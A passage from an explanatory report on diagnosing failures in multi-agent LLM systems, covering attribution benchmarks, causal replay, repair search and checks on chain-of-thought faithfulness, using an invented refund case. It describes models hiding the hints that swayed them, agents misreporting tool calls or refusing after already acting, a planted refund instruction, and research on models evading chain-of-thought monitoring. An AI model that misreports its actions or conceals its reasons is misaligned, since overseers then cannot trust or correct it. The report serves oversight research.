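Accuracy also depended on when the mistake happened. In Magentic-One's runs, GPT-4o found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a bad plan, often has no visible effect until a later step fails. A late mistake tends to leave evidence nearby, such as a failed tool call.

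TraceElephant also includes the systems themselves, so a judge can rerun them to check its proposed answers. GPT-4o first proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. Software then replayed the run up to a suspect step, altered that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Step accuracy rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs out of 220. The test is weaker than either definition of the decisive step because it stops after three steps and doesn't show whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose the short window because many runs failed for reasons that one correction couldn't fix, and because longer windows added random variation.

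### When the labels are uncertain

The quality of the labels limits how well a model can score, and annotators often disagree about the labels. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had contributed to a failure. Of all the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three annotators, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Agreement is harder to reach on this task than on choosing one decisive step, because annotators can also differ in how many steps they mark. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks for only one step but still calls the task "inherently ambiguous" in long runs. It uses three annotators and keeps a label if two of them agree.

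Annotators seem to agree more on programming tasks. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators reached 0.78 on a similar scale when they looked for the earliest decisive error in coding runs. The researchers then checked 30 of the labels with counterfactual tests and concluded that the labelled steps were probably on a path that led to the failure, but not that they were its only cause.

Language models also disagree about which step caused a failure. To label 1,496 failed runs, *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each name the root-cause step. All three agreed on 766 runs, about half. Two of the three agreed on another 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. Even unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

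Some of the answers that benchmarks mark as wrong are therefore defensible. Bi and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.1's answers on Who&When and found that many named a step that came after the labelled one in the same chain of events, such as the point where an agent submitted the wrong answer. A judge given no exact definition could not have determined which of these steps the benchmark counted as correct.

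Disagreement doesn't explain all the errors. Bi and colleagues also built a set of 303 failed runs with known faults, by inserting a fault into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. AgentScope found the exact step in 28–35% of them. GPT-5.1, reading the whole trace at once, found it in about 3%, or about 19% if answers up to three steps away counted. The comparison favours AgentScope, which looks for the same ten kinds of failure that the researchers inserted. Even with that advantage, and with much less doubt about the right answer, it missed the exact step in about two-thirds of the runs.

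### One run or many

The retailer can reduce the ambiguity by giving the judge the full trace, the correct outcome and an exact definition of the decisive step. It should also ask for a few candidate steps, with a reason for each. For the refund, a useful answer would list the subagent's omission at step 4 and the unchecked payment at step 6, since the retailer may want to fix both.

Attribution may be more reliable across many runs than for a single run. On the long runs in Who&When, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors overall, though they were wrong about most individual steps. A retailer with several hundred wrong refunds could count how often the judge selects each component and start its repairs with the most frequent one.

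That works only if the judge's errors aren't all biased in the same direction, and the TraceElephant results suggest they might be. If a judge tends to miss early mistakes, it will attribute too few failures to the orchestrator's planning and too many to the components that act later. The retailer should check a sample by hand before relying on the totals. For a single refund, it should treat the named step as a possible cause, then correct that step and rerun the rest before changing the system.

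## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

A judge's choice of step 4 is a hypothesis that the system would not have refunded the order if the subagent had reported the 14-day rule. The trace can't show whether this is true, because it records only what happened. To test it, an investigator has to go back to a recorded point, change the suspected cause and run the system from there.

Input attribution also changes part of the history, but it measures only the probability of one recorded action. In a replay, the later steps can respond to the change. If the subagent's answer were changed to "14 days", the orchestrator might check the order and ask the customer to wait, ask about exceptions, or issue the refund anyway. A single rerun is weak evidence, because the models' outputs are partly random. The investigator has to repeat both the altered and unaltered runs many times and compare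 how often each ends in a refund.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a run as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the ones before it. The variables are the familiar states, actions and observations, plus an outcome score y between 0 and 1 that the user defines. For the refund case, y could be 1 if the system pays and 0 if it doesn't. An intervention, written do(·), sets one variable by hand, and the system then decides everything after it afresh. Shah's open-source tool offers five:

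| Intervention | What changes | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing: the model chooses again from the same state | The orchestrator decides again at step 6 |
| Action | The investigator dictates an action | The orchestrator has to answer the customer's question at step 6 |
| Observation | A different result comes back | The subagent's answer becomes "14 days" |
| Context | The history contains an edit | The memory note disappears |
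| Policy | Another model takes over from that step | A newer model handles steps 5–7 |

The same intervention can lead to different outcomes, so the tool repeats it K times. It then reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval, which is the range of plausible values for that share given chance variation.

Shah locates the cause by resampling. The tool keeps every step before step k as recorded, lets the model choose again at k, and measures how much less often the run ends badly. All the later steps are rerun too, so an early step can seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose the decision at step 6 were a coin toss and nothing else mattered. Resampling step 2 would still prevent half the refunds, because each rerun tosses the coin again at step 6. Shah therefore picks the latest step where resampling still reduces bad outcomes, with a confidence interval for the reduction that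 excludes zero.

In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out the preceding decision, so resampling the call doesn't change the outcome, and the decision is the step that meets the rule.

The step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the orchestrator, resampled at step 6, pays 9 times out of 10. After 10 reruns, a single exception could be chance, and the rule might pick step 4. After 100 reruns, there would be about 10 exceptions, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would pick step 6. Resampling also misses causes that act consistently. If the memory note made the orchestrator pay every time, resampling with the note still in the context would change nothing, and the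 investigator would have to edit the context instead.

Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with a known cause built in. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the tool correctly identified that step. These tests show that the calculations work, but a real run has many more steps and no known cause to check the result against.

### Dividing the credit between two causes

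Earlier evidence suggested that the memory note and the 7-day rule both contributed to the refund. Suppose the retailer tests this by rerunning the case from the first step, 100 times in each of four conditions. In some conditions the scaffold deletes the note, and in some it replaces the superseded policy in the search results with a second copy of the current one. The numbers are invented.

| Memory note | Superseded policy | Refunds in 100 reruns |
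|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 90 |
| Removed | Present | 30 |
| Present | Replaced | 20 |
| Removed | Replaced | 5 |

Removing the note alone prevents 90 − 30 = 60 refunds, and replacing the policy alone prevents 90 − 20 = 70. These add up to 130, but making both changes prevents only 90 − 5 = 85. Most of those 85 refunds needed both causes, so either change alone was enough to prevent them, and adding the separate effects counts them twice.

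Shapley values, which can score the parts of a context, can also divide the 85 prevented refunds between the two changes. Each change's share is its average effect over both possible orders. Removing the note prevents 60 refunds if it comes first and 20 − 5 = 15 if it comes second. Replacing the policy prevents 70 if it comes first and 30 − 5 = 25 if it comes second.

Note: (60 + 15) / 2 = 37.5

Policy: (70 + 25) / 2 = 47.5

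The shares now add up to 85. They are still estimates from a limited number of reruns. The note's share combines all four proportions, so its standard error, in the usual approximation, is

½ √[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 100] ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that distance on either side, from about 30.5 to 44.5. The note clearly mattered. Whether the policy mattered more is less certain, because the 10-point gap between the shares comes down to 30 refunds against 20, which could easily be chance.

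The note's effect also looks smaller here than it did under leave-one-out removal, where the refund call was about 150 times as likely with the note as without it. That figure was for one exact call at one step, whereas here we count any refund at any point in a rerun.

The table is more useful than the shares for choosing a repair. Replacing the policy is the better of the two single changes, but it still leaves 20 refunds in 100, so the retailer needs to make both changes or add a check to the payment code.

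Shah applies the Shapley value to the steps of a run, keeping some steps as recorded and resampling the rest. In a synthetic case that went wrong only if two steps both failed, the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. The three shares added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. When either of two causes would have been enough alone, testing them one at a time gives both a score of zero, as leave-one-out did with two copies of the old policy. Formal definitions of actual cause are attempts to solve this problem.

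### Three tools that search for a repair

Resampling doesn't require knowing the right action. Other tools have a model propose a correction, then check whether the run succeeds with it. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the orchestrator's messages. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections to label the decisive steps in failed runs. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest edit that turns a failure into a success.

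| | DoVer | AgenTracer | CausalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The orchestrator's plan, or its instructions to another agent | One action, trying each step in order | One step, trying each in order |
| Who proposes it | GPT-4o, from the log | DeepSeek-R1, from the log and the correct solution | A model that also sees the correct answer |
| What counts as success | At least two of three reruns succeed | The corrected run succeeds; the earliest such step becomes the label | Any of three replacements leads to success |
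| Result | 17.6–49% of edited runs succeeded | More than 2,000 labelled runs, which trained a small model | 555 of 1,299 failures repaired (42.7%) |

DoVer divides a run into trials, each starting when the orchestrator makes a new plan. Its success rate was 17.6% on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set and 49% on school mathematics. Two other methods, which had the system criticise its own final answer and try again, repaired none of 26 failures from one of the harder sets. That comparison favours early over late correction, but it doesn't show how often a plain rerun from the same point would have worked.

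DoVer's most useful feature may be that it identifies trials that didn't actually test the hypothesis. In one case, the hypothesis was that a run had failed because a web-browsing agent hadn't found a data file. The agent opened the file as instructed, but the run failed again, so Ma and colleagues counted the hypothesis as refuted. In another, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. They counted that result as inconclusive, as they did 48 of the 72 edited trials in one of the harder sets. After they added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

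AgenTracer takes its labels partly from failed runs that it corrected and partly from successful runs into which it inserted a fault. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on these labels, found 37–43% of the decisive steps in Who&When's short runs and 21% in its long ones. The best frontier models of 2026 have since done better. The correction method favours early steps, because the model proposing corrections is given the solution and the search stops at the first success. In the refund case, that model would probably replace the request for refund rules at step 2 with a direct answer to the customer. This would prevent the refund, so the search would label step 2 as decisive and stop before reaching the subagent's omission at step 4.

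CausalFlow has the highest total, but in many cases it didn't actually rerun the task. When no program could execute the later steps, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked. The paper is inconsistent about whether this applied to its arithmetic tasks, but it did apply to 181 repairs on two web-search benchmarks. People checked samples of those predictions and found that 86–91% were right. CausalFlow also relied heavily on knowing the correct answer. On one of these benchmarks, it repaired only 21.9% of failures with the answer, and withholding it lowered that rate by 21 percentage points. A retailer investigating a new kind of failure often won't have the correct answer.

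### When the repair works but the diagnosis is wrong

A corrected run can succeed by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Complete reruns repaired at most 6.9% of them within three attempts, while a single targeted correction repaired 20.15%. The corrections helped, but some of the corrected runs might have succeeded without them.

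The more corrections a tool tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to work by chance. If a rerun with no correction succeeded 5% of the time, trying 20 useless corrections would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, certify a root cause whenever a corrected rerun gives the right answer, and they repaired 65 of 141 failures on questions about proteins. They freeze everything before the correction, which removes random variation from those steps but not from later ones. Their software keeps trying corrections until one works or it reaches its limit.

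The remedy is to subtract the successes that would have happened without the correction, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) also recommends. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this with a placebo. They restore the run to the moment before step t and let the agent continue five times after the corrected action a′, then five times after its original action aₜ:

causal repair = success rate after a′ − success rate after aₜ

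The test environment is the simulated back office of an online retailer. Some tasks involve compensation for a late delivery, with an outdated policy filed alongside the current one. Thirteen frontier models each read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The best score was 51.3 points, but the scores were too close to rank the models reliably. In the refund case, the replays with nothing changed serve as the placebo, and they produced 90 refunds. Without them, the retailer would credit its two changes with preventing 95 refunds instead of 85.

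The placebo controls for luck, but a repair that really works can still be in the wrong place. Forcing the orchestrator to answer the customer's question at step 6 would prevent the refund, whatever had caused it. The experiment would show that step 6 was a good place to intervene, but the old policy would still be in the library. Canale and Soulis accept that an effective repair need not correct the earliest cause. Location still matters, though. Making one strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

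Many failures also have several possible repairs. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Fu and colleagues studied 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced the model's earlier replies, one at a time, with the word "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's remaining messages. In 151 conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result, and in 100 of those, more than one reply had this effect. A tool that stopped at the first improvement would have reported a single cause in all 151. In a smaller experiment with an unedited control, 57 of 219 edits improved the result, 35 made it worse and the rest did not change it.

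A correction can also supply the solution. If an investigator changed the subagent's answer to "this order does not qualify, so tell the customer to wait", the orchestrator would probably comply, but the test would show little about the missing 14-day rule. Canale and Soulis guard against this by allowing only one replacement action and removing any free text that could contain a plan. For the refund, the best correction is the smallest accurate one: "refunds are allowed after 14 days".

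### Attribution without reruns

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for systems that can't be rerun, using only the trace. It starts from a user's complaint, such as "The configuration specifies 42. Why did you use 40?" A language model looks for the steps that introduced, repeated or displayed the error, and the software joins them into a graph that leads to the complaint. The model then suggests repairs. To test a repair without carrying it out, the software deletes the affected steps from the graph and calculates how much of the connection to the complaint disappears. A repair passes if it removes at least 80% of the connection and the model rates it as sufficient.

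On Who&When, SIRCA found 44% of the decisive steps in short runs and, with five different models, 22–31% of those in long runs. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on 50 runs from wireless-network engineering in which several steps could be at fault. It found 36% of the faulty steps in an average run, more than the two simpler methods they tried, but about 20% of the steps it named were correct, compared with 23% for the others.

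SIRCA needs far fewer resources than replay and can't trigger a real payment, so it is a reasonable way to choose suspects, but it can't confirm them. Its graph is only a model's hypothesis about what caused what in the run. If the model wrongly connects step 2 to the refund, deleting step 2 from the graph will appear to prevent the refund. SIRCA also looks for the cause of whatever the customer complained about, which may not be the refund. A customer who has just received $240 may complain only that nobody said where the parcel was. SIRCA can start from a description of the failure instead, but somebody has to notice that the refund was wrong.

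### Getting the same run back

A replay is informative only if the unchanged run behaves much as it did originally. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and Shah notes that hosted models vary even at zero, where they should always choose the most likely one. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses, and that choice may affect the rest of the run. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their edits at temperature zero, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Some current frontier models don't accept a temperature setting.

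Shah found that a local model reproduces a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns against relying on a seed, even for local software. For a hosted model, the investigator can at least measure how often reruns reproduce the recorded action.

Another remedy is to play back the recorded part of the run without calling the models. Luan and colleagues' tool, SymTrace, restarts the system and intercepts every request to a model or tool. It returns the recorded reply if the request matches the one in the record, and stops the replay if it doesn't. From the point of the intervention onward, the system calls the models and tools again. The original failure recurred in 81% of replays, compared with 68% of complete reruns. The other 19% of replays diverged after the playback ended.

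*Chronicle* (2026) uses recordings to test changes to ordinary code. A developer chooses which parts of the run to execute again and takes everything else from the record. The retailer could confirm, without calling a model, that a new check in the payment code blocks the refund. The retailer couldn't learn how the orchestrator would have responded to a different rule, because the record contains no response to that rule.

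A vendor may also have retired the model that made the decision. Replaying the run on its successor changes the model, which is Shah's fifth intervention, so the result applies to a different system. If the successor refuses the refund with nothing else changed, the retailer learns that an upgrade might help, but not why the old model paid it. A firm that expects disputes can run its tests before the retirement date, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

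### Tools, data and cost

The four conditions in the refund example contain 145 refunds, so the experiment would pay out $34,800 if the real payment tool were attached. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses imitations. The retailer could also use an imitation payment tool, or end each rerun when the orchestrator requests a payment, since that request is the decision the retailer wants to explain.

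*Replayable Financial Agents* points out that an imitation tool with a fixed list of replies fails when the altered agent asks something new. If the orchestrator responds to the 14-day rule by checking where the parcel is, the imitation has to return a location that fits the rest of the case. The investigator also has to reset any simulated database between reruns, or the second rerun will start with the order already refunded by the first.

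Live data causes the opposite problem because it changes after the original run. By the time anyone investigates, the order might be 30 days late, and a refund would be correct under the current policy. The replay therefore has to use the date and order status from the original run. Web pages also change. Saved copies cover the pages that the original run opened, but an altered run may follow a link to a page that nobody saved.

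Restoring what the models could read isn't always enough. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, note that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services require snapshots of the environment, because they can't be reconstructed from the text history. For example, the order lookup might return the right 9 days while the payment system behind it still contains the original refund. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore doesn't treat matching observations as evidence that a repair will be useful. Canale and Soulis avoid most of these problems because their whole environment is a simulation they can restore exactly, an advantage few deployed systems have.

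The cost of replaying rises quickly with the length of the run, because a model rereads its whole context at every call. If each step adds the same amount of text, doubling a run's length roughly quadruples the text the model processes. Resampling each of n steps K times, and running each sample to the end, then costs K(2n + 1)/3 times as much as the original run. The failures in Canale and Soulis's benchmark average 66 steps, so five reruns from every step would cost about 220 times as much as the original. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the bill but doesn't change how it grows.

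Stopping each rerun early saves money but weakens the test, because the investigator doesn't learn how the altered run would have ended. Testing fewer suspects is a better way to save money. The refund experiment needed only four conditions because the provenance graph and input attribution had already reduced the suspects to two. Trying every combination of ten suspects to explain that one $240 refund would take 1,024 conditions, or 102,400 reruns at 100 per condition.

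## Checking the system's own account of its reasons

Asking the system why it issued the refund takes one model call, while replaying the run can take hundreds. The answer will probably be clear and plausible, but a language model generates it the same way as any other text, which doesn't guarantee that it matches what influenced the decision. An investigator therefore has to treat the answer as a claim and check it.

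### Reasoning, explanations and messages

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. In the refund case, it would include whatever the orchestrator wrote between learning that the order was 9 days late and requesting the payment. That text was in the context when the model wrote the request, so it may have helped cause the payment as well as describing the reasons for it.

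*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how reasoning affects the actions of small agents that had to decide whether to move a file that might be locked. In one test, the file's lock status had changed since the start of the task. Without reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was locked and 4 where it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text that reached the opposite conclusion, the action tended to follow the replacement.

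An explanation given afterwards cannot have affected the action. When someone asks the orchestrator "why?", the scaffold sends the old context back to the model with the question added, and the model writes an answer that fits. The answer shows what looks reasonable given the context, which may not be what influenced the decision. Such answers still have some value. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an evaluation of 18 frontier models which, according to its title, found that self-explanations help to predict what a model will do. The message at step 7 is also an explanation after the fact, although nobody asked for it.

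A message between components, such as the 7-day sentence, is excellent evidence of what the orchestrator received, but much weaker evidence of the policy's contents or of why the subagent produced that wording.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of written reasoning has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
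3. Keep the cases where the model switches to that answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention a hint that changes their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found that they mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, depending on the model.

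DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. The rate also depends on how cases are judged, as two methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for Young's cases.

The differences between hints are more useful for the refund case. Models mentioned a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The memory note is closer to the second hint because it also concerns past behaviour. If the orchestrator's reasoning doesn't mention the note, that is only weak evidence that the note had no effect.

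Young also counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer, so a short reply didn't need to cover anything else. Either way, the customer reads only the final message and so often doesn't learn about the hint.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

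Agents also receive information from tools, and their reasoning seems to report the influence of that information less reliably than the influence of information in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, the question was about a county vote on resettling refugees, and a profile or set of emails suggested the user's politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. The researchers checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

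All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came from a tool. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it directly.

A low rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue in the first place. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

unrecorded influence = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record it, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers contain an unrecorded influence. This share was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. OLMo 3.1-32B had the largest difference in R, but it seldom followed cues from tools, so it had few unrecorded influences of that kind.

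Instructing the model to name its sources and explain how each one shaped the answer narrowed the gap in reporting between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because reporting got worse for user messages. A retailer that adds such an instruction therefore has to test whether it works on the model it uses.

The experiment measured opinions rather than payments, used tool calls written by the researchers, and included no closed frontier models. But it is better evidence about agents than the older hint tests, because it kept the text the same and changed where it arrived.

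### When a task is too hard to do silently

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. They say the tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, though no short text can describe everything a model computes. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests. This is a fair defence of what the model did write, but it helps an investigator less, because the hint the model left out is what changed the answer.

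A second reply is that the difficulty of the task matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning from tasks where it tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't have to. When a hint states the answer outright, a model doesn't need to write anything about it.

METR, which evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models clues to mathematics problems they could not solve alone, so a model that got the answer right must have used the clue. The clues varied in difficulty, and some took several steps to decode. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that were too hard to use without written reasoning. The model plausibly both hid its steps and failed to mention the clue in only three of them. Another model, which read the reasoning but not the clue, detected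 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others.

However, reasoning that shows all the main steps meets METR's standard even if it gives the wrong source for the clue, such as a dream. That is enough to detect that a model used a clue, but someone investigating the refund also needs to know where the rule came from.

The refund decision is also easy. A model can compare 9 days with 7 without writing anything down, and can probably take account of a one-sentence memory note just as easily, so METR's result offers little assurance here. METR's detector suggests that the orchestrator's reasoning is better used to look for gaps. If the text never explains why someone who asked for a parcel's location should receive money, something may be missing from it.

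The models METR studied date from 2025, and more tasks may become easy in this sense for newer ones. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. OpenAI notes that its findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

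Planting a hint also detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model writes a justification for an answer it has already chosen. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found internal signs that a model can choose a tool call before it starts to write. Davies and Bearman describe two other kinds. In the first, the model needs to produce the text, but the words don't describe its computation. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance changes as expected. In the second, the exact wording carries hidden information, so paraphrasing the reasoning should make the model perform worse.

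### From the stated reason to the action

Even when the reasoning is accurate, the action may not follow from it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, distinguishes two possible mismatches, one between the reasons and the stated decision and one between that decision and the action. The experiments used poker, where software can calculate a reasonable move for comparison.

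The agents nearly always did what they said they would do. When they had to state their decision in a labelled line, the action contradicted it 0.7–1.8% of the time. A program that guessed the decision from ordinary sentences reported contradictions 22–26% of the time for two of the same models, mostly because it mistook moves the agent had considered and rejected for its decision. A retailer that extracts reasons from free text automatically could make the same mistake.

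The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule under which it should raise. It then called instead, describing its hand as marginal. Misapplied rules like this made up a third of the model's errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically halved how often these errors occurred.

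The refund has a similar gap, although the orchestrator erred in the other direction. "Policy allows it" means that the refund was permitted, but doesn't give a reason for paying it.

Other agents' actions contradict their words more directly. In three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, and all six sometimes refused a request in their final text after they had already called the tool to carry it out. Someone who read only the reply would think the model had taken no action.

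### What the orchestrator could not report

Suppose the retailer asks the orchestrator why it paid, and it answers, "The order was 9 days late and policy allows refunds after 7 days, so I refunded $240." The answer is sincere in the only sense that applies to a model, because everything in it matches the context the orchestrator received. But it is wrong about the policy, and a more honest model with the same context would be wrong too.

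The retailer could ask the subagent instead, but only if the scaffold saved the subagent's context. Otherwise it would be questioning a new copy of the model that had not received the search results. The retailer can't learn from either model why the memory note was there, because the scaffold's code added it.

A model's reasoning can also lose its qualifications before a user sees it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's internal computation from its raw reasoning, the provider's summary of that reasoning and the explanation shown to the user. They warn that a summary can remove hedging and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They leave measuring these losses to future work, but the tests of compacted contexts and merged memories found heavy losses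 of a similar kind.

In the refund case, the subagent might have written that two policies disagreed and that it was unsure which was in force. The orchestrator would still have received only "refunds are allowed after 7 days", and the customer would have been told only that policy allowed the refund. Each handoff would have made the rule sound more certain without any new evidence. This is another reason to have the subagent report conflicts and return the document's identifier and date with the rule.

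### Messages that are not text

All these checks assume that a person can read the messages. Davies and Bearman describe research models that reason in lists of numbers, called continuous internal states, instead of words. They say that no frontier developer has confirmed using this design, but that it could be more efficient. They also mention an OpenAI report that included "plain-language interpretations" next to the reasoning of some subagents, presumably because the original was hard to follow. Someone has to check these interpretations too.

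Models could in principle also pass internal states to each other. If the subagent had sent the orchestrator numbers instead of the 7-day sentence, the trace could store them, but nobody could check them against the policy by reading them. The investigator could still replay the run, replacing those numbers with the ones the subagent produces when it has read only the current policy. That would show whether the message affected the decision, but finding out what it meant would require the methods for examining a model's internal states. A retailer therefore has good reason to require that models communicate in text when they make decisions about money.

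### Reasons that agents log as they act

Developers can require an agent to record its reasons at every step instead of asking for them afterwards. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record with three main fields: the intent behind an action, the observation the agent drew from the result, and the inference about what to do next. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a database failure checks the network addresses, rules them out, finds that one machine isn't accepting connections and revises its plan. The record links the new plan to the step that prompted it.

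For step 5 of the refund case, an entry might look like this:

```
intent        Check whether the order qualifies for a refund
observation   The order is 9 days late; the rule is 7 days
inference     The order qualifies, so issue the refund
```

The agent writes this entry before anyone complains, so the complaint can't influence it. Fixed fields also let the retailer compare thousands of runs, for example to find every refund the customer hadn't asked for. But Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent fills in the fields itself and may rationalise. The entry above doesn't mention the memory note. Requiring an entry also changes the system, because the model has to write extra text that may affect its next action.

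One way to check an agent's account of its actions is to record its behaviour independently. Separate programs capture its tool calls, shell commands and changes to files in a log that the agent can't alter. After the run, software compares that log with the agent's own record and calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how well they match. It looks for calls that the agent invented, left out or reported with different inputs.

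An error in Vispute and Kadam's own deployment shows why the inputs to tool calls matter. An agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region of a cloud service, but its tool call had sent "region=Ashburn". They give few details of the incident, and it need not have involved deception. A reader of the agent's account would still have believed that the agent had checked Montreal. Comparing only tool names would have missed the error, because the agent did run a search.

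The proposal has no published results on how often such mismatches occur. In the refund case, the orchestrator called the tools it reported, with the inputs it reported, so its account would get a perfect score, but that score would not explain the refund.

### Checking an account against the records

To check the orchestrator's answer, an investigator can break it into separate statements and compare each with the best available evidence:

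1. Compare statements about actions with the tool calls and with records that the system doesn't control.
2. Trace statements of fact to their original source, even if another component supplied them.
3. Check whether the decision follows from the stated reasons.
4. Change each stated reason, replay the run several times and see whether the decision changes.
5. Do the same for any likely influence that the account leaves out.

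The last two steps can use the invented reruns from the replay experiment, in which the unaltered system paid 90 times out of 100.

| Part of the account | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It refunded $240 | The payment provider's record | True |
| The order was 9 days late | The order database | True |
| Policy allows refunds after 7 days | The policy in force | False: the rule is 14 days |
| It paid because of that rule | 20 refunds in 100 with the old policy replaced | Supported |
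| No mention of the memory note | 30 refunds in 100 with the note removed | A major omission |

So the account is partly faithful, because it includes one influence that mattered and leaves out another. The table also shows that the false statement about the policy came from the subagent, while the orchestrator itself left out the note.

Step 4 is necessary because an agent may not need the evidence it cites. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), some tool-using agents still acted when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. Changing the delay is another useful test. If the 7-day rule governed the decision, the orchestrator should stop paying when the order is 6 days late. The investigator should also compare the explanations from the reruns. If the orchestrator gives the same explanation with and without the note, it contains no information about the note's effect.

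These checks are needed even when the outcome is correct. *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable relationship between models' accuracy and how much their reasoning determined their answers.

The retailer could have a model do some of the comparing, but should be careful about letting it judge whether an account is sound. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three models a set of computer-security analyses along with the code, the reasoning and the correct answers. The panel marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three models accepted an explanation that misdescribed how the program measures text and therefore reported a security flaw that could not have occurred. Looking up the date on a policy is much easier, and would have been enough to expose the false statement in the refund case.

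## Looking inside the models that made the decision

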